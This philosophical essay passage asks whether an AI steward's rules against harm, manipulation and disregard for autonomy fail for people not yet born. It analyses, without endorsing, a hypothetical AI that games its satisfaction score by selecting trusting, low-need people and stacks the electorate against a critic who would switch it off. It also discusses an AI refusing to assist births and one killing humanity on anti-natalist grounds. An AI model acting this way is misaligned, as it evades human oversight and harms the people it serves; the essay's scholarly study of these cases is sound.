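Whether people lose anything by being taught to want less depends on what makes a life go well. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts the answers into three groups. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

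Parfit tested the desire-based theories with an imaginary drug. It gives you no pleasure, but you wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and you have a lifetime's supply. If every fulfilled desire makes a life better, the drug has improved yours, which is hard to believe.

Preferences that are easy to satisfy work differently, because they remove wants instead of adding them. To compare the two, suppose that one unit of resources meets one want and that the drug adds ten wants that take almost no resources to meet.

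| Resident, on 10 units | Wants met | Wants unmet | Share met | Met minus unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wants | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Ordinary wants and the drug | 20 | 10 | 67% | 10 |
| Cheap preferences | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

The drug improves all three scores: the number of wants met, the share met and the number met minus the number unmet. Preferences that are easy to satisfy improve the last two and leave the number met unchanged. Designers who noticed this might score the steward by the number of wants met, so that it no longer gains by trimming anyone's wants. But it would then gain by adding trivial ones, and the designers would probably end up with a settlement of people who crave many small things that the steward can supply with no effort.

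A more careful theory counts only what people want for their lives as a whole. Parfit thought this theory solved the problem of the drug, because most people would rather not spend their lives addicted, even with a plentiful supply. It also protects adults who already have wants. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones and become happier still. Someone who wants to honour their present attachments could be worse off for taking it, even though they would be glad afterwards.

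The boy at school has no career or settled goals for the theory to protect. By the time he can form a view of his life as a whole, the school has already influenced that view, and he may sincerely prefer a quiet life in a small room to any other.

Zwarthoed's own theory counts only rational preferences, which she defines, following Arneson, as those a person would have after careful and reasonably well-informed deliberation. This rules out some cheap preferences. No one who understood the effects on their health would want to live on too little food, unless they had a further reason, as hunger strikers do. But Zwarthoed concedes that adults deliberate with the habits and tastes they acquired in childhood. So the boy could deliberate carefully about small rooms, with all the facts, and still like them.

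Theories based on pleasure give the right answer about the drug, since it causes no pleasure. But they also imply that the steward doesn't harm the boy, because he is spared years of frustration and his contentment is real. He would be worse off only if people with few wants also enjoyed life less, perhaps because they missed the excitement of striving for something. That may well be true of some people, but the steward could check for it and choose preferences that are both easy and enjoyable to satisfy.

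An objective list looks more promising, because a child who learns not to want something good may still be worse off without it. For example, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes living in relation to animals, plants and nature. If the boy gets 5 units when he would have had 10, he has less space, less medical care and perhaps no garden, and these are losses even if he doesn't mind. The same is true if the steward would otherwise have doubled the supply.

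But in the original case he gets 10 units with or without the lessons. His room is the same size and his food is the same. He loses nothing on an objective list that contains only things like space, health and friendship, because he has as much of each as before. His preferences can also be for valuable things. As Zwarthoed points out, watching sunsets takes few resources, and many theories of well-being count it as valuable.

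There is a loss here only if the list includes an item such as caring about what is worth caring about. Barry seems to have had something like this in mind, since he was horrified that people did not miss the trees. On that view, a resident who longs all her life for a garden she will never have is, in one respect, better off than a neighbour who has never thought of wanting one. This isn't absurd, since many people would refuse a pill that cured them of missing someone they loved. But a designer who adopted this view would have to accept some frustration as part of a good life and decide, on behalf of people not yet born, what is worth longing for.

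Barry was uneasy about that too. People disagree about what a good life is, and he thought it presumptuous and unfair to settle the question for future generations. He suggested leaving them options instead, which raises the problem of how to measure options. If we count them, choosing whether to brush your teeth before or after a shower matters as much as choosing a career. If we value a set of options by the one people like best, we are again judging by whether preferences are satisfied, and people who prefer small rooms lose nothing when the large ones disappear. Zwarthoed looks to autonomy for a better measure.

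Even the right list of what makes a life good would not show that the introduction harmed Ana and Ben's daughter. If longing for gardens is part of a good life, her life lacks something, but she would not have existed without the introduction.

### A formula for harm

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for an AI to calculate. Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed one of the best-known definitions in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). It compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person if the AI had taken some default action:

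harm = expected value of max(0, *U*(default outcome) − *U*(actual outcome))

*U* is the person's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for them. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count, so a gain for one patient can't cancel a loss for another.

Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. A second drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the recovery rate is the same. But half the patients it kills would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients by preventing their recovery, while the first drug harms nobody. An AI that subtracts some multiple of the expected harm from its score will choose the first drug, as most doctors would.

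This works well for medicine because the patient wants to live whichever drug they get. But the formula takes *U* as given and doesn't specify which preferences the AI should use when its action changes them. Suppose the steward teaches a girl to need 10 units instead of 20, and *U* is the share of her wants that her ration meets. The table gives the harm for three ways of choosing *U* and three rations.

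| Preferences used for *U* | 10 units with or without the teaching | 5 units instead of 10 | 10 units instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she learns | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Those she would have had otherwise | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| In each outcome, those she has there | 0.5 − 1 is negative, so 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If her ration stays at 10, the harm is zero whichever preferences we use. The formula can count a cut in her ration as harm if we judge both outcomes by the same preferences, but it never counts the change in her preferences as harm by itself.

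The last column is the case in which the steward would have doubled the supply had it not changed the girl. To count that as harm, we have to judge both outcomes by preferences she would otherwise have had but never held, which is the lock-in problem again. It is also unclear which education should count as the default. Lippert-Rasmussen considered using the preferences a generation would have had if the previous one had not intervened. Zwarthoed objects that adults can't bring up children without influencing what they want, and that carrying on as usual is an arbitrary standard, since the usual upbringing in rich countries already teaches expensive tastes. A steward allowed to choose its own default could pick a school that teaches modest wants.

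The formula cannot compare outcomes for Ana and Ben's daughter because *U* has no value for her in the default outcome, where she does not exist. If the designers entered zero for non-existence, the difference would be 0 − 1, and the harm would again be zero.

### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers deny that harming people requires making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2004 that an act harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, early death or bodily damage, even if they would not have existed without it. Seana Shiffrin had defended a related view in 1999, using the example of a rich man who flies over an island dropping cubes of gold, one of which breaks somebody's arm. The victim keeps the gold and may be better off overall, but the rich man has plainly harmed him.

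This helps with both failures of the steward's rule. A clinic that knowingly creates a child with a painful disease harms that child, even though the only alternative was to create a different child. Someone can also be harmed by an act that benefits them overall. If the steward's designers replaced their comparative rule with "do not cause anyone to be in a bad state", the steward could not justify filling its settlement with miserable people by saying that they would not otherwise exist.

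The future people the steward wants, however, do not suffer pain, early death or bodily damage. Shiffrin's account of what makes a state bad even favours the steward. She held that harm involves a serious conflict between a person's will and their experience or circumstances. An ordinary resident who wants 20 units and gets 10 lives with some conflict of this kind every day. The steward removes that conflict for her contented successor by changing the successor's will.

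Another version of the repair sets a minimum and treats anyone whose life the steward causes to fall below it as harmed. If the minimum is a share of wants met, people with 100% of their wants met are not harmed. If it is a quantity of resources, the result depends on the amount. A minimum of 8 units permits the plan, while a minimum of 15 forbids it. But the higher minimum also forbids the steward from helping any couple have a child, because the budget provides only 10 units per person.

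Harman's approach measures bad states partly against normal human health, so the designers might be able to count it as a bad state if a person couldn't want anything beyond the next meal. But plenty of healthy people already like small rooms and plain food, and the steward needs only to make such people more common. If the designers instead called a person's state bad because an agent chose their preferences for its own convenience, one person could be in a bad state while another with exactly the same character was not. The designers would really be objecting to the steward's reasons, and an agent may be able to wrong people without harming them.

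### Rules strict enough to forbid births

Dropping the comparison also makes the rule much stricter in ordinary cases. Every child will feel pain at some point, so if causing a person to be in pain is harm, helping anyone to have a child is harm too. Shiffrin thought this made having children harder to justify morally than people usually suppose. An AI bound by such a rule might refuse to help people have children.

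D'Alessandro distinguishes an AI that follows plausible moral rules from one that is safe, meaning that it does not unduly harm or endanger people. He argues that an AI can follow such rules and still be unsafe. It can also be safe without following them. For example, a rude, dishonest chatbot may be quite safe if it talks only to a few experienced researchers.

Many deontologists accept his main example, the principle that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. On this principle, a harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms. Creating a person causes both pains and pleasures, and the pleasures in a typical life may not be dramatically greater than the pains, in which case having children is impermissible. This argument for anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, doesn't assume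 that most lives are bad.

D'Alessandro takes a related argument from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that applies to nearly everything an agent does. Everyday acts change when children are conceived, and so help cause the existence of people who will suffer and cause suffering, as will their descendants. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, an agent should therefore do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to deontologists. D'Alessandro thinks deontologists can give a good reply, which is that the special objection to causing harm applies only to behaviour that increases somebody's risk of suffering harm.

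An AI that accepted anti-natalism might refuse to help with births. D'Alessandro worries that it could go further, because some deontologists think an agent should break a rule now if that is the only way to avoid breaking it more often later. Suppose the AI expects people to use it to help create 10²³ new minds, for example by settling other galaxies. If it regards each creation as a wrong it would commit, it could decide to prevent them all by painlessly killing everyone alive today, a far smaller number. D'Alessandro concludes that designers should put safety first when it conflicts with morality, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction.

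His cases concern AIs that would stop people from being born, whereas the steward would allow people to be born as long as they suit it. But the principle he examines could also lead to the steward's plan. If the AI counts each met want as a benefit and each unmet want as a harm, an ordinary child given 10 units would have ten of each. The benefits would not exceed the harms, so the AI would not be allowed to help create the child. A child with easily met preferences would have ten benefits and no harms. An AI that followed this principle strictly would have a moral reason to allow the births only of people who want no more than it can give them.

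## Whether a ban on manipulation covers people who do not yet exist

The steward's second rule, against manipulation, forbids it to change what people believe or want by getting around their judgement. The steward can break this rule without making anyone worse off. Tricking a boy into liking small rooms would break it even if he were happier for the rest of his life, so the rule could forbid some of what the rule against harm allows. But "changing" what people want seems to assume that they already want something, and Ana and Ben's daughter wanted nothing before her parents met.

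### What manipulation requires of its target

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between force and honest argument, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts based on pressure, trickery, hidden influence and bypassing reason.

Pressure means attaching a bad consequence to what someone would otherwise do. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. This kind of manipulation requires a target who already has a will, since there must be something the target would rather do.

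Manipulation that bypasses reason requires less of its target, who must be able to reason but needn't have settled wants. The usual example is a subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, though real ones probably don't work. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation perverts the way a person "reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", which covers a schoolboy whose preferences are still forming. It doesn't obviously cover a girl whom the steward selected as an embryo, because she forms her preferences in the ordinary way, even though the steward picked her temperament.

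Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The encyclopedia objects that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people call them manipulative. A girl may never learn why the clinic chose her embryo, so one cause of her trust in the steward would be hidden from her. The steward could tell her, but she would still have the same genes, whereas people who learn how an advert works on them may be able to resist it.

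The account of manipulation as trickery comes closest to covering people who don't exist yet. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The target must be able to hold the faulty attitude, but need not have had a will beforehand. If the steward governs badly and selects embryos likely to become people who trust it anyway, their trust will be misplaced. But it is a stretch to say the steward tricked them, because it never offered them a reason, good or bad, to trust it. Liking plain food isn't a faulty attitude, so this account might cover loyal traits but not most preferences that are cheap to satisfy.

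Other definitions require the target to have a will already, so by these definitions nobody can manipulate an embryo. Under Robert Goodin's 1980 test, an interference is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the presumed will of the person subject to it. Gregory Whitfield defines manipulation partly as an attempt to make someone want or do something other than what they seem to want.

Selecting embryos may be closer to manipulating a situation. In an example by Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him. He gets his bed by changing the psychiatrist's situation, without fooling her as he fooled the officer. The political scientist William Riker described such tactics, which include gerrymandering,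 as "structuring the world so you can win".

Suppose an AI steward fills the electorate with people who trust it. One of its present critics is a woman who runs for the council every year, promising to switch it off. The plan leaves her beliefs unchanged, but she now faces voters whom the steward picked. If the plan manipulates anyone, it manipulates her. The steward's rule against manipulation doesn't protect her, because it covers only what people believe and want.

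The steward might reply that somebody has to be born, and that any choice of embryo favours some temperament. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him. Inevitability doesn't excuse the steward either, but the selected child, unlike Jones's rival, didn't exist yet when the steward chose.

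### An account written for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes incentives, intent, covertness and harm as possible elements of a definition of manipulation by AI systems.

Researchers can find influence incentives like the steward's by drawing a diagram with arrows leading from the system's actions to its score. The system has an incentive to control anything on a path from its actions to its score. In the steward's diagram, a path runs from the choice of embryos, through the next generation's wants, to the share of wants satisfied.

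Carroll and colleagues say an AI has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, without claiming that it has a mind like ours. They want to separate systematic influence from accidents, such as a half-trained system manipulating someone by chance while trying things out.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

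Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires a baseline for comparison. One candidate is the person's initial state, but people change anyway, often for the better. Another is the "natural shift", or how the person would have changed without the system.

| Element | Teaching a child to trust the steward | Choosing an embryo likely to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Present | Present |
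| Intent | Present, if the steward plans the lessons for this purpose | Present, if it chooses for this purpose |
| Covertness | Present, if the child doesn't know what the lessons are for | Nobody exists yet who could know or accept |
| Harm | Depends on how the child would have developed otherwise | No initial state, and no natural shift for a child who would not have existed |

Incentive and intent describe the agent, so they apply whether or not the person affected has been born, but covertness and harm describe that person. A definition of manipulation that requires all four therefore leaves out the embryo, even though the steward's reasons are the same as they would be with a living person.

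Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more, even though the program has to influence pupils to be useful. A ban based on this definition would also forbid the steward to run a school. Other definitions are narrower. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This excludes a child who hasn't been conceived, because that child isn't a user.

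### Creating Bob and altering Alice

Carlsmith explains why the difference between the two columns might matter morally. In his boulder example, you create joy-loving Bob instead of paperclip-loving Alice. Suppose instead that Alice already exists, and you break into her house while she sleeps and alter her brain so that she loves joy. Either way, the world ends up with one person who loves joy, but altering Alice overrides her will, because she already had values and didn't want you to change them. Bob had no earlier values to override, and he is glad you created him.

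This argument suits the steward, because Ana and Ben's daughter is in Bob's position. But Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we may give new people any values we like. He imagines a dictator who populates the future only with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime, and he accepts that this could still be tyranny. He also points out that the people we create might dislike the values we gave them, and that existing people might object to the newcomers. The dictator hasn't overridden the values of any of his copies, though, so if he is a tyrant, it is for a different reason from the one that makes it wrong to alter Alice.

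Carlsmith also doubts that the distinction can support a whole ethical theory. Under this distinction, turning Alice into Bob is something like killing her, while never creating her is no loss to anyone. Parfit showed how hard it is to build an ethics on that contrast.

Children fall between Alice and Bob. Carlsmith considers a parent who wonders whether to teach a child to share, when the child might be an admirer of Ayn Rand at heart who would, on reflection, despise the lesson. He thinks the question may have no answer, because a very young child is still partly unformed and has no settled values for the parent to respect. A rule that allows only influence the person would endorse therefore gives the parent little guidance.

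If the rule protects only existing values, a steward has a reason to start shaping the boy's preferences as early as possible. At four, he has no opinion about the size of rooms, but by fourteen he may want a workshop, and changing his mind would then override a preference he already has. Carlsmith is wary of this reasoning, since a paperclip-lover could dismiss Carlsmith's own values as childish and offer to raise him properly.

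Even if an agent starts shaping someone's values early, it might still override values the person has already formed. Carlsmith makes this point about AI training. Some people who want to give AI systems human values say they are creating a new being, Bob, rather than altering an existing one, Alice. But training adjusts a system repeatedly, and the system may acquire values that later adjustments override. Schooling also takes years, and a lesson at ten can override a preference the pupil formed at seven.

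The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits young children better because it doesn't depend on whether the target wanted something else before. He holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals a reason for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. On his account, if the steward chose its lessons by how many resources they save, it would be manipulating its pupils even if every lesson were true.

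### Plans made before a birth

Suppose somebody hides a bomb in a nursery, with a timer set for six years. The children it injures hadn't been conceived when he set it, but nobody would accept that as a defence. Similarly, if the steward writes a deceptive textbook today and a girl born next year reads it at twelve, the steward has manipulated her.

The philosopher Alfred Mele has said that, strictly speaking, manipulating someone requires that they exist at the time. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, sees no problem with the idea of manipulating a person before they exist. We don't have to choose between these views in the textbook case, because only the planning happens before the girl's birth. By the time she reads the book and is deceived, she has beliefs and can reason. The same goes for television programmes, AI tutors and anything else the steward prepares in advance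 and uses on people later.

Adding the words "including people not yet born" to the steward's rule would make this explicit, but it wouldn't protect the child from selection. Without the selection, the girl would not have existed, and it doesn't bypass her judgement at any point in her life. The textbook is different, because without it she would have had the same mind and different lessons. Genes do go on working after birth, which might make selection seem like a bomb with a long delay, but the bomb injures children who would otherwise have been unhurt.

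Editing a couple's only embryo is harder to classify. The girl would have existed without the edit, but with a different temperament, so the steward has changed what she will want. Yet an edit that only makes her prefer small rooms leaves her as able as anyone to weigh evidence and change her mind. The case for calling the edit manipulation would be much stronger if it made her gullible, because it would weaken the judgement that the rule is meant to protect.

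With partner choice, the people the steward might manipulate are the parents. Suppose it flashes Ben's face at Ana several times before showing her his profile, a trick that made faces more appealing in the dating experiments. The rule forbids this because it is hidden influence on a living woman. So the steward instead tells Ana and Ben openly that it would like them to meet because they both have modest needs and their children probably would too. They like each other and have a daughter. The steward has manipulated nobody, yet the daughter is just as convenient as she would have been after the trick.

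Protecting the parents has some use. Some couples would refuse if they knew what the introduction was for, and a few refusals might start an argument about the whole programme. But parents can waive this protection, and the child has no say in that decision.

### The zygote argument

Mele also devised a well-known test of whether designing people before birth differs from ordinary causation. It is set in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote (fertilised egg) would grow into a man who brings it about, and assembles that zygote atom by atom inside a woman called Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane, well informed and self-controlled. He thinks over whether to do the act that would bring about the event, decides that it is best and does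 it.

Mele's zygote argument runs:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

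Mele is undecided about the first premise. Philosophers usually discuss the argument as a challenge to compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible in a deterministic universe. But it also bears on the steward, who, like Diana, chooses a zygote for what the adult will do. If Diana's planning makes a difference to Ernie, choosing an embryo for its loyalty might affect the child in a way that chance would not.

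In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr contrast Ernie with Sweet Sally, another of Mele's characters, who is in Alice's position. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, psychologists replace her values with those of a murderer, and the next day she kills her neighbour. Many people think that she isn't responsible. One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed her capacity to shape her own values. Ernie, who is in Bob's position, had no such capacity to bypass, because Diana finished her work before he was born. So this explanation can't excuse him.

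In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer argues that the intentions behind a birth make no difference to the adult's responsibility. He imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident despite using contraception. Their wish not to have a child is plainly irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for something he does at thirty. Their intentions would be just as irrelevant if they had wanted a child, or had even hoped for that very act. In a second example, a robot implants a zygote in Mary because a random-number generator came up with 1. Fischer can't see what would change for Ernie if Diana implanted the same zygote instead. He admits that someone who starts from Diana's case could reason in the opposite direction, and he calls the result a stalemate.

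Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, thinks that Diana's case differs from ordinary causation, and that we miss the difference if we look only at the zygote. A zygote can't fix thirty years of behaviour by itself, so Diana also has to put it into circumstances that will interact with it as planned. Schlosser calls this matching of person and surroundings indirect manipulation, and ordinary causes don't involve it.

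Arranging someone's circumstances is not always so serious. In Schlosser's example, Eduard is the sort of man who would break a promise in a certain situation, and Diana sets up that situation. He still seems responsible, because the situation only brings out the character he already has. But if Diana also arranges everything that forms his character in childhood and everything that transforms it later, Schlosser's intuition is that Eduard is neither free nor responsible, and that the same is true of Ernie.

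On this view, it matters how much else the steward controls. If it runs only the clinic, the child grows up among people and events that the steward didn't choose, and her case looks like Fischer's robot example. If it also runs the school, the AI tutor and the food supply, her case is closer to that of Schlosser's Diana. The steward could still obey the ban on manipulation at every step, since the child doesn't exist yet when it makes the selection, and each later lesson may be open and true. A ban applied to one act at a time wouldn't account for how the acts fit together. But Schlosser's case rests on an intuition about total control that Fischer doesn't share.

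Kearns presents the defenders of the zygote argument with a dilemma. If Diana's manipulation is what makes Ernie unfree, then ordinary people, whom nobody designed, may be free even if the universe is deterministic. If it isn't, the argument doesn't need her, and it should be possible to find a convincing case without a designer. Either way, the argument doesn't show that determinism rules out freedom. But the dilemma doesn't help the steward much, because it leaves open whether the manipulation makes Ernie unfree.

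Mickelson suggests another explanation, which is that Ernie may lack free will because he didn't create himself. This is a matter of luck and has nothing to do with deterministic laws. Nobody else created themselves either, so a child the steward selected would be no worse off in this respect than one born by chance.

No real agent could predict a life as Diana does. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that perfect prediction is impossible in a world with laws like ours, even if determinism is true. The steward has only polygenic scores, so it can't predict how any one child will vote, but it only needs to shift how the settlement votes as a whole.

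It is doubtful whether this weaker kind of design makes anyone less free. De Marco and Cyr know of only one case in the literature in which somebody designs a person from the start but the person's choices are undetermined. They think it is hard to construct a version in which the person meets the usual conditions for free will in an indeterministic universe but still seems not to be responsible.

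None of these replies settles whether Diana wronged Ernie. He could be fully responsible for what he did and still resent her for creating him to get it done.

### Whom current rules protect

Laws and company policies on AI manipulation were written with products and chatbots in mind and don't mention embryos, but their wording still shows whom they were meant to cover.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone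 else. The ban binds both the companies that provide such systems and those that use them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory note to the Act, includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist", so the influence needn't be hidden.

The Act would protect a couple if an AI at a fertility clinic deceived them about their embryos and significant harm was likely. The Act also counts harm to other people, but it would be hard to show that the selection had harmed the resulting child. The embryo itself could not be manipulated, because it makes no decisions and has no behaviour to distort. Schoolchildren have extra protection because Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, but that ban also requires significant harm, which would be difficult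 to prove if the pupils grew up content.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency, whether or not this harms them. This protects anyone Claude might influence, including people who aren't using it. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The steward could pass that test by telling Ana and Ben's daughter everything.

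The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering the user in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts. That rule protects users, but the document also commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This commitment is broad enough to cover a plan to mislead the next generation of schoolchildren, but the document doesn't specify whether it also covers choosing who is born into that generation.

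An AI that followed all three documents could still run a fertility clinic that gave every couple accurate scores for each embryo, including a score for trust in authority, and let them choose. The rules against manipulation would protect the couple from lies and pressure, but would not protect the future child from being selected for trust.

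## Whether a duty to respect autonomy covers people who do not yet exist

The steward's third rule, respect for autonomy, protects a couple's decision to pick the embryo most likely to trust authority, because the choice is theirs. Their future daughter has not yet made any choices to respect. But respecting autonomy can also mean making sure that people grow up able to run their own lives, and that duty might cover her.

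### Two senses of autonomy

Zwarthoed's argument about cheap preferences concerns upbringing and uses a distinction from the philosopher Matthew Clayton. Educators who treat autonomy as a precondition avoid instilling any values or preferences in children, because children can't yet agree to them. Those who treat it as an end state may instil particular values, as long as they also teach children the skills to challenge those values later.

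The steward's rule is a narrow version of the precondition. It protects people's choices, so it doesn't apply before conception, when there is no will to override. Clayton's wider version also covers small children. He uses it to argue against raising children in a religion, but Zwarthoed doubts that it could work for consumption. Any upbringing shapes what children want to consume, and if parents held back, advertisers would have more influence. She cites research suggesting that children under eight don't understand what adverts are for. Embryos raise the same difficulty, since every embryo has some temperament.

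An end state is a standard for how people turn out, so an agent can plan to meet it before they exist, as an architect can plan fire exits for tenants who haven't been born. It also avoids the comparison that made the rule against harm fail. If the steward creates a girl who can never reconsider what she wants, she falls short of the standard even though she would not otherwise have existed. Carlsmith allows for duties like this. He says one way to go wrong in creating new agents is to deny them resources or rights that their creator owes them, which can happen even if they are happy to exist.

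### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". He was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court exempted Old Order Amish children from a compulsory schooling law. Their parents had argued that secular education could eventually destroy the Amish way of life. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, Feinberg disagreed with the Court because he thought the parents were severely limiting their children's choice of life and career.

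Millum reconstructs Feinberg's argument in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*. Adults have autonomy rights, such as the right to practise a religion or choose a job. A child can't exercise these rights yet, but other people can violate them in advance. For example, a two-month-old baby can't walk, but anyone who cut off its legs would already be violating its right to walk down the street one day. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", which adults must keep safe until the child is old enough to use them.

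The bioethicist Dena Davis extended the idea to choosing between embryos. *Harms to "Others" and the Selection Against Disability View* attributes to her the view that implanting an embryo at risk of a genetic disease instead of a healthy one violates the future child's rights-in-trust. She also objected to deaf parents who set out to conceive a deaf child, because the child could not participate fully in hearing culture. By similar reasoning, an AI steward that selects a child to be trusting would be closing off a future in which she opposes it.

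*Genetic modification and genetic determinism* replies that genes narrow a child's future only if they largely settle how she will live. Genes for deafness may come close to doing that, but genes that influence trust come nowhere near it. Today's genetic scores predict personality so weakly that the embryo scored as most agreeable out of ten could still grow up to be a fierce critic of the steward.

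It is also unclear how open a future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible", but no upbringing achieves that. Millum gives the example of Graeme, who turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter from a sect that admits only people baptised as infants, so she can never join. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer. Both parents close off options, but it is hard to believe that either has violated a child's rights. Providing every option would also be ruinously expensive. To keep open everything that free political speech protects, parents or the state would have to give each young adult the means to publish a newspaper and broadcast on television.

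A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but Millum argues that Feinberg gives no method for working out which options belong in the range. He also argues that respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide now. If Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen and he says yes, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. So even if a child will have autonomy rights at twenty, it doesn't follow that those rights bind anyone while she is two. The example of cutting off a baby's legs doesn't show this either, because doing so violates the baby's existing right to an intact body.

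Millum's point about preferences helps the steward most. An adult's autonomy rights don't prohibit other people from changing his preferences. Hypnotising a man without his consent so that he stops liking whisky would wrong him, but telling him that heavy drinking raises his risk of cancer would not, even if it had the same effect. If shaping an adult's preferences doesn't in itself violate his rights, shaping a child's preferences can't violate in advance the rights she will have as an adult. Brainwashing a child until she can't think for herself does wrong her, but Millum thinks this is because it damages her capacity for autonomy, whatever she ends up preferring.

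In *No right to an open future*, Millum goes further and denies that there is any distinctive right of this kind. He holds that the justified claims made in its name rest on children's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes. This may change little for ordinary parents, but the choice between these two grounds matters for the steward. If the claim rests on what would be better for the child, a selected child has no claim, because no better life was available to her. For her to have one, creators would have to owe the capacity to think for oneself to anyone they create, however the child would otherwise have fared.

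### Habermas on programming by others

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that genetic design threatens autonomy in a way that upbringing doesn't. Parents who want their daughter to be a pianist have to treat her as someone who can answer. They give her reasons, even if she is too young to follow them, and at sixteen she can argue, give up the piano and work out why it mattered so much to them. She can't argue with a genetic programme, which Habermas called "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". In his view, someone who rejects the intention behind it can respond only with resignation or resentment.

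Habermas thought that a designed person might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life or as her designer's equal. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a designed person can never change places with her designer. The damage he described is to her understanding of herself as free and equal, which he believed people need in order to act as moral agents. He did not claim that the designer takes away anything she has a right to. He made an exception for design that prevents extreme suffering, since a doctor can presume that the future patient would consent.

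The inequality is greater with the steward than with parents. Parents grow old and their children may end up looking after them, whereas the steward could still control the food supply when the girl is sixty.

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy, among others, asked why it should matter where a person's genes came from, since everyone's genes come from somewhere and nobody chose their own. Habermas answered that once people can choose a child's genes, the child can demand that they justify what they chose or neglected to choose. He conceded that some training, such as drilling a small child in tennis before she can refuse, is as irreversible as a genetic change and deserves the same criticism. With this concession, his objection covers any lasting influence, genetic or not, that the child had no chance to refuse and can't undo. He also said that the objection would lapse if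 the person could painlessly reverse the change herself.

Embryo selection causes Habermas more trouble than editing does. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin challenged him to explain cases where the intervention determines who the child is. Habermas accepted that a boy whose parents selected his sex can't sensibly complain that he should have been a girl, because he could not have been that girl. He replied that other people can still criticise such a choice when the child can't. That may be right, but they can't object that the designer interfered with a life the child would otherwise have led as its sole author.

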